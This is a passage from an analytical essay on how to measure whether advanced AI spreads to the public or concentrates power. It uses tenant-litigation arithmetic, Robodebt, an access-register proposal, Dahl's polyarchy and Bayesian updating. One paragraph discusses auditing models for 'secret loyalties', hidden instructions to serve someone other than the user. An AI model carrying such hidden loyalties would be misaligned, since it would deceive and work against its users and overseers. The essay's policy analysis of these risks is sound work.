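Part of this check remained. In late April the Pentagon was still using Claude, which was built into highly sensitive systems, under older terms that both sides thought too restrictive. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, and the White House was looking for ways to let other agencies use it. A company can still refuse when its rivals can't match what it has, though refusing has consequences. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

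OpenAI and Google say that their agreements respect the two limits Anthropic wanted. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to judge that. The department describes what it may do as "lawful operational use", so the public's protection depends on what the law allows and whether anyone enforces it.

When two sides have the same model, the side with more data and legal powers gets more out of it, as surveillance shows. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a country of 16 million, but officers could read only some of the post. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $2 per million input tokens, a government could have a model read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a million people for $10,000 a day. A newspaper could afford that too, at least for a few days, but it doesn't have access to people's messages.

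### When both sides' gains cancel

Governments and companies can also use AI to answer the people who complain about them. Suppose tenants in public housing take 1,000 complaints a year to court, and the city's housing department has 5,000 staff hours for replying to them. A proper reply takes 10 hours, so the department can fight 500 complaints and has to settle the other 500. Tenants win 10% of the cases it fights.

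AI then makes complaints easier to write, and filings double. A year later the department automates most of its replies, so each one takes two and a half hours.

| | Before AI | Only tenants have AI | Both have AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints filed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints the department fights | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Complaints it settles | 500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Tenants who win in court | 50 | 50 | 200 |
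| Tenants who get something | 550 | 1,550 | 200 |

For a year the tenants have leverage, and an assessor who measured outcomes then would report a great success. After that the tenants are worse off than before anyone had AI, although they file twice as many complaints and win four times as many cases. They used to get most of what they got because the department was short of time, and with AI it no longer is.

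The two sides' gains from AI needn't cancel out. If AI also improved the tenants' evidence, so that they won 30% of contested cases, 600 tenants would get something, slightly more than at the start. Automation on the other side weakens the advantage of better arguments much less than the advantage of having more cases. A sensible department would also keep settling the cases it expected to lose.

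In the example, the number of contested cases rises from 500 a year to 2,000. Judges' work has not been automated, so if the number of judges stays the same, the queue grows by 1,500 cases a year. Delay helps a tenant who is fighting an eviction, but it hurts one who needs a broken boiler fixed in winter. A similar rise in cases is already happening in Colorado, where the federal court expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). AI-assisted suits are only part of the reason, as immigration petitions are rising too. Companies are also adapting. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, written by defence lawyers, recommends that companies assess such suits early and consistently to control their costs.

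Carmel Shachar, who runs a health law clinic at Harvard, has the same worry about medical insurance, where patients and insurers may end up using AI to argue with each other. In an article carried by POZ, she warned of "an AI-enabled treadmill that just speeds up".

The stronger side can also be the one that files lawsuits in large numbers. Georgetown Law cites evidence that consumer debt collection companies are using AI in state courts. Their business relies on *default judgments*, which they win when the person they sue never replies. AI might help ordinary people more here than anywhere else in the legal system, because even a simple reply forces the company to prove its case.

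### Courts, legislatures and auditors

Public institutions can protect people who never use AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that estimated benefit recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income and sent them bills for supposed overpayments. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but automation raised the number of cases checked from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had claimed from one woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. It later agreed to repay about A$721 million to hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had never sued.

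That took about four years. Hadshar worries that checks and balances like these evolved to work at human speed and may not keep up with a government that has a vast AI workforce. In the interview with Qureshi, she favours several remedies, including giving several branches of government the best AI systems. The access register should therefore split governments into at least four groups: the executive, the legislature, the courts and the auditors. Otherwise a new military contract would count as wider access for "government", even though it might leave a parliamentary committee further behind the ministry it oversees.

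An auditor may get more out of AI than a newspaper can, because an auditor can demand documents. If a ministry's 40,000 invoices include 20 corrupt payments, an auditor with time to check only 400 at random by hand has an 18% chance of finding at least one, even if the auditor recognises every corrupt payment in the sample. Reading all the invoices with AI would raise that chance to the 88% worked out earlier for the newspaper, even though the AI misses most of the corrupt payments.

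Some of these institutions already have AI, though not necessarily the best. In September 2025 the leaders of the US House of Representatives announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. Judges in England and Wales got Copilot Chat on their official devices the same year. Both are general office assistants, useful for summaries and letters. To compare them with what a defence ministry has, an assessor would need to know which model each body uses, whether staff may put secret documents into it, how much use the body can afford, and who could switch it off. If the executive chooses the legislature's supplier, or can cut off the legislature's access as suddenly as it shut down Fable 5 in June, the legislature has little protection in the disputes where it most needs AI.

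Hadshar sees other limits. A tool that helps citizens or legislators coordinate could also help people planning a coup. Strengthening one check on power can also weaken another. For example, auditing AI models for *secret loyalties*, meaning hidden instructions to serve somebody other than the user, could stop a company from seizing power. But it could also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to disable its models if a government tried to misuse them. Qureshi pressed her on whether many of these ideas only change who ends up with the most power. Hadshar conceded some of this but wasn't hopeless, because many people now each have a little leverage and AI might help them act together faster than ever before.

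Better AI can't give a watchdog more powers or make it willing to use the ones it has. A court hears only the cases that somebody brings, and an auditor who reports to a minister can find corrupt invoices and still see nothing happen. A legislature led by the president's allies may choose not to investigate. The assessor should apply the same test to these bodies as to the tenants' union, and count the programmes that governments have stopped, the money they have repaid and the documents they have had to release.

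## Combining the measurements into a warning sign

An assessor who has measured the waits, filled in the access register and collected figures on use and results still has to decide what they add up to. Imagine two worlds in which one company develops a system that can do most of a lawyer's work:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals match it | Six rivals, after 2 months | One rival, after 5 months |
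| The public can use it | After 24 months | After 6 months |
| Time when one company has it alone | 2 months | 5 months |
| Time when only a few companies have it | 22 months | 1 month |

Two assessors can measure correctly and still prefer different worlds, because they are worried about different things. One who looks at the lag to the first rival will think World A is safer, because its developer has the capability to itself for two months instead of five. One who looks at the lag to the public will prefer World B, where a tenant waits six months for a good AI lawyer instead of two years.

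A formula could combine the two waits by counting a month in which one company has the system alone as k times as dangerous as a month in which a few companies share it. The danger before the public gets access is then 2k + 22 in World A and 5k + 1 in World B, and these are equal when k is 7. Someone who mostly fears a coup might set k at 50 and prefer World A, while someone who mostly fears an oligarchy might set it at 2 and prefer World B. They can't settle who is right by measuring AI systems. The formula also assumes that danger builds up evenly, although a takeover might be impossible in two months and possible in five. It is better to report the two waits separately.

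### Speed to rivals and breadth to the public

The warning sign therefore has two parts. *Speed to rivals* is how soon another developer can match a capability without the first developer's permission. It is relevant to the danger that a single actor comes to dominate everyone. *Breadth to the public* is how far small firms, civil society and individuals have moved through four stages: being allowed to use a capability, being able to afford it, using it, and winning something with it. It is relevant to the danger that several powerful actors together dominate everyone else.

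The assessor records breadth separately for each group. A tenants' union that can afford to run a model on only forty of its forty thousand filings has little more than permission to use it, even if a nearby newspaper can use it much more broadly.

A rival offers less protection if the same government can stop both companies. According to Raschka, by 3 December the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so a customer who lost access to Chinese models would fall back about three months.

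Political scientists have faced a similar problem in measuring democracy. *Polyarchy* (Dahl, 1971) separates *contestation*, how freely people can oppose the government, from *inclusiveness*, the share of the population that may take part. Britain had highly developed contestation by the end of the eighteenth century, but only a tiny fraction of the people could take part until Parliament widened the vote in 1867 and 1884. The Soviet Union had almost no contestation but universal suffrage, so on inclusiveness alone it would have ranked above Switzerland, where women still couldn't vote in national elections when Dahl was writing.

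Dahl named the four extreme combinations, and each has a rough equivalent for AI:

| | The public has usable access | The public lacks usable access |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals catch up quickly | *Dispersed capability* (Dahl's polyarchy) | *Joint domination* (competitive oligarchy) |
| Rivals catch up slowly | *Dependence on one supplier* (inclusive hegemony) | *A single dominant actor* (closed hegemony) |

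In World A, a single actor dominates for two months, followed by 22 months of joint domination. World B has a single dominant actor for five months, then moves almost directly to dispersed capability. Most real capabilities will be somewhere between the corners, as Dahl thought most countries were.

Fast spread among rivals does reduce the danger of a single dominant actor, which is the one in Forethought's report on coups.

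Rivals can dominate jointly only if they can cooperate, at least against outsiders. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six AI companies and the American president had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement shows that the leading companies are few enough to reach a deal with each other and the government. A safety agreement isn't evidence of a cartel, though, and the public may well benefit from this one.

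Dependence on one supplier is easy to overlook because adoption figures can look excellent even when that supplier could withdraw everyone's access. Stead and Hobbs warn that societies may come to need AI systems after the alternatives have disappeared, and that a company controlling AI services that governments and industries depend on could dictate terms and resist regulation.

Power can become concentrated even when AI capability is dispersed. If machines do the work of soldiers and taxpayers, a government may stop needing its people, even if they all have excellent AI. A count of well-matched rivals also doesn't show who controls each one. Dahl mentions critics who complained that countries with competitive national politics were full of private associations run by a few people, and six competing AI companies could each be run that way too.

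An optimist might reply that World A is only an early stage. Dahl expected countries to become stable democracies more easily if elites first settled how to compete with each other and then let everyone else in (Boese and Wilson 2022, *A Short History of Contestation and Participation*). Britain roughly followed this sequence, over most of a century. Boese and Wilson doubt that anyone has tested the idea properly, because contestation and participation overlap as concepts and researchers have often measured them with data that others collected for different purposes. An assessor who expects World A's companies to open up should be able to name something that would make them do it.

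### How much each observation is worth

Fast spread among rivals should change an assessor's mind much less than usable access for the public. An example with invented probabilities shows why.

The assessor starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the public will keep its leverage over the powerful as AI improves. They then estimate how likely each observation would be in either case:

| Observation | If the public keeps its leverage | If the public loses it |
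|---|---|---|
| The capability spreads quickly among rivals | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Small firms and citizens' groups get usable access | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The probabilities for rivals are close together because companies copy each other whatever happens to everybody else.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, the public keeps its leverage in 500 and loses it in the other 500. The capability spreads quickly among rivals in 400 of the futures where the public keeps its leverage and in 350 of those where it doesn't. An assessor who sees the capability spread quickly is in one of those 750 futures, so the chance that the public keeps its leverage is 400 ÷ 750, or about 53%.

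Usable access occurs in 300 of the good futures and 75 of the bad ones. An assessor who sees usable access instead should put the probability of a good future at 300 ÷ 375, or 80%.

There is a quicker way to do the same sum:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the public keeps its leverage ÷ probability if it loses it)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes as how much better a hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. A chance of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Fast spread among rivals multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14. Usable access multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, or a chance of 80%.

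Intelligence analysts use a less mathematical version called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. They list the possible explanations and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. Heuer also recommends bringing in people with different perspectives, because most of us are bad at thinking of all the possibilities. The example above has only two possibilities, but the public might also keep its leverage in some countries and lose it in others.

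Since the probabilities are guesses, the assessor should see what happens if they are wrong:

| What changes | Chance the public keeps its leverage, after fast spread among rivals | The same, after usable public access |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 80% |
| The starting chance is 20% | 22% | 50% |
| The starting chance is 90% | 91% | 97% |
| Usable access has a 0.3 chance in bad futures, not 0.15 | 53% | 67% |
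| Usable access has a 0.5 chance in bad futures | 53% | 55% |
| Fast spread among rivals has a 0.3 chance in bad futures, not 0.7 | 73% | 80% |

The last row explains a lot of the disagreement about diffusion. Someone who thinks the public could lose its leverage only if one project races ahead would expect slow diffusion in nearly all the bad futures. Fast spread among rivals is therefore good news to them, and raises their estimate from 50% to 73%. The 0.7 in the original example assumes that several well-matched companies and governments could disempower people just as well. So the two sides should argue about that number rather than about how many months behind the latest Chinese model is.

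If usable access is nearly as common in bad futures as in good ones, it is also a weak sign of which kind we are heading for. This could happen if companies sell AI cheaply to everyone while governments stop needing people.

The chance also changes when something fails to happen. If rivals don't catch up quickly, the assessor should compare 0.2 with 0.3, and the chance falls from 50% to 40%. That is a bigger change than the three points gained when rivals do catch up, so speed to rivals is more useful for warning than for reassurance. If the public doesn't get usable access, the assessor should compare 0.4 with 0.85, and the chance falls from 50% to 32%.

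An assessor who sees both fast spread among rivals and usable public access can multiply the two ratios to get 82%, but only if the observations are independent within each kind of future. They may not be, since the public gets access partly through open models from rivals. If usable access never came without fast spread among rivals, seeing the fast spread too would add no information, and the answer would stay at the 80% that usable access gives alone.

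The starting figure of 50% is invented too. The nearest thing to an expert estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, the experts thought that power centralisation had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if organisations took practical steps to prevent it. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the global collapse of democracy. Using 10% as the chance that the public loses its leverage would change the starting figure in the table above to 90%. This is probably too optimistic, because the public can lose its leverage without any such catastrophe.

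### The reading for December 2026

Each row of this table has its own confidence level, meaning how confident an assessor can be that better data wouldn't change the reading:

| Measurement | Evidence | Reading | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December | Fast | Medium for released models; low for unreleased ones |
| Permission | Anyone may use Claude Fable 5.2 where Anthropic sells access; only vetted users may use Mythos 5.2 | Broad for most work, narrow for hacking and biology, and revocable everywhere | High for who may use these models; low for who can veto a user |
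| Use | 18.8% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter; 17% of small EU firms and 55% of large ones did in 2025 | Growing but uneven | Medium for people and firms; low for civil society |
| Intensity | OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices; an ordinary subscription costs $20 a month | Very unequal between developers and the public | Low, because developers don't publish use by recipient group |
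| Leverage | More Americans sue without a lawyer, with no clear rise in wins; an AI adviser brought small Kenyan businesses no detectable benefit on average | Few signs of gains so far | Low, because there are few studies and some used old models |

The speed row has some support from inside the industry. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how close the race is, but he is also in a good position to know.

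A lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability. The average gap that Epoch AI found in early 2026 was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also isn't steadily shrinking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

In the intensity row, prices are falling, which helps the public. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens in June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5.2 costs $8, so the same money buys 25% more input. But Anthropic also sells a fast mode that produces text up to two and a half times as quickly for double the price. The extra speed could matter to a law firm with a deadline the next morning, though it is no use to a newspaper searching old invoices.

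The table has no total because a total would let a good row cancel out a bad one. If each row had a score out of ten, the total would stay the same when permission rose from 5 to 9 and leverage fell from 5 to 1. An automatic alarm at a fixed score would be no better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise recommends using indicators of AI progress to structure continuing assessment, not as "trip wires". An assessor could redo the table every three months and investigate any row that has changed.

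The rows also show the public getting ahead of one of the main rivals, which happens in neither World A nor World B. Anthropic's customers could rent Claude Fable 5.1 about seven weeks before Moonshot had an equally strong model to offer.

Different capabilities belong in different cells of the two-by-two table. Reading invoices and drafting court papers are close to dispersed capability, at least when measured by speed and permission. Finding software flaws is closer to joint domination, because developers choose, with good reason, who gets their strongest models for it. Outsiders can't fill in either part of the indicator for unreleased models.

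None of this amounts to the usable access in the updating example, because small firms and citizens' groups would also have to afford AI and use it. Permission alone is weaker evidence than usable access. Suppose the assessor expected general sale in 90% of the good futures and 60% of the bad ones, since companies want customers in both. Seeing general sale would then raise the chance that the public keeps its leverage from 50% to only 60%.

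The warning sign is the speed row staying fast while the permission row narrows. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models could start such a change if other developers did the same and the pauses dragged on. The companies would still be months apart, but the public would fall further behind all of them. A short pause with a published reason and a condition for ending it is much less worrying.

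### Six ways to get it wrong

The most common error is to count the organisations with access without sorting them by kind. In June, TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations had received the Mythos preview since April. Anthropic's own figures were different, but a total alone doesn't show whether a newspaper or a union was among them.

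Standard measures of market concentration have the same weakness. One common index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, explains that four equal firms score 2,500 and a single firm scores close to 10,000. World A's seven companies would score about 1,430 for the 22 months in which the public has nothing, while World B's two would score 5,000 for their one month. The paper cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration isn't by itself a reliable measure of market power.

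Averaging across groups can be just as misleading. In World A, six rivals each wait 2 months and the public waits 24, so the average across the seven recipients is 5.1 months. In World B, the rival waits 5 months and the public 6, so the average is 5.5. World A looks slightly faster, although its public waits four times as long. Any single percentage or lag for "society" or "the economy" is therefore suspect. The supply-chain paper cites research on ordinary business that found concentration rose in national product markets between 1990 and 2014 but fell in local ones. This can happen when a national chain opens a branch in a town that used to have one shop.

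Another mistake is to assume that an open model is one the public can use, typically by treating the day its weights are released as the day the public gets the capability. Open models have caught up with closed ones partly by growing too big for most people to run. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored only about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips. But at 4 bits per parameter it would almost fit on one of today's top gaming cards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 40 times the size and needs 44 of those cards. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) says it looks like a historic release, and it may be one for companies with data centres.

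People also mistake revocable access for possession. An assessor can check for this by asking what the group would still have if the developer or its government withdrew the model, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. The assessor can put rented and owned models in the same table, but should mark which is which.

Unreleased models are easy to ignore because only launches have public dates. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally and puts it on sale in April, and a rival matches it in June. Counting from the launch, the rival is two months behind and the public has no wait. Counting from January, the rival is five months behind and the public waits three months. A report that measures every lag from a launch date has probably ignored unreleased models. Including them could also shorten a rival's lag, since the rival may have secret models too, but it can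 only lengthen the public's wait.

The last error is to reward companies for their user counts. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are good evidence that people find it useful, but poor evidence that OpenAI is sharing power, because a supplier gains power as more people depend on it. If politicians or journalists gave companies credit for user counts, a company could also raise its count cheaply by giving away a weak model. Companies would find it harder to manipulate the share of users who could move to a comparable model from another company within a week, or the number of tenants whose boilers now work.

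### Overlapping groups and dangerous capabilities

One objection is that the recipient groups overlap. A nurse may use AI as an employee of a large hospital, as a union member and as a parent. A local newspaper is both a small firm and part of civil society, though one owned by a billionaire may in practice be neither.

The assessor can deal with most of the overlap between groups by classifying each use instead of each person, asking whom the person is acting for and who could stop them. The nurse's hospital account belongs with large firms. The hospital pays for it and may be able to read what the nurse types, so the nurse can hardly use it to prepare a pay claim against the hospital. A personal subscription belongs with individuals, even if the same nurse uses both accounts on the same day. A newspaper can count as both a small firm and civil society, which is a problem only if someone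 adds the groups together.

The two halves of the indicator also overlap. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, it showed that a rival had caught up and also gave other hosts a model to sell to the public. Boese and Wilson trace much of the confusion in research on democracy to such overlap, and to scholars choosing their data before deciding what to measure. Writing down in advance what counts towards each half addresses this. Moonshot's own service counts towards speed, and what a tenants' union can do with the model counts towards breadth.

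A more serious objection is that broad diffusion isn't always safe, because criminals get the capability too.

This is true, and the indicator doesn't measure it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and note that avoiding one doesn't mean avoiding the others. They also note that misuse can do severe harm even when a system works exactly as its maker intended. An assessor therefore needs a separate measure of misuse, and shouldn't treat a low score for breadth as sufficient reason to publish the weights.

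For most capabilities the two aims don't conflict much. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards against hacking and other misuse interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some in which the request was harmless. Where a capability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, hardly anybody would want the public to have it. The assessor should then check whether the people who have it answer to anyone, by looking for independent auditors, a court that can intervene, and a legislature that knows the capability exists.

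Misuse could also lead to concentration. If someone used a widely available model to carry out a devastating attack, a government might take control of the strongest systems with most of its citizens' support. People who want AI to stay widely available therefore also have a reason to limit access to its most dangerous abilities.
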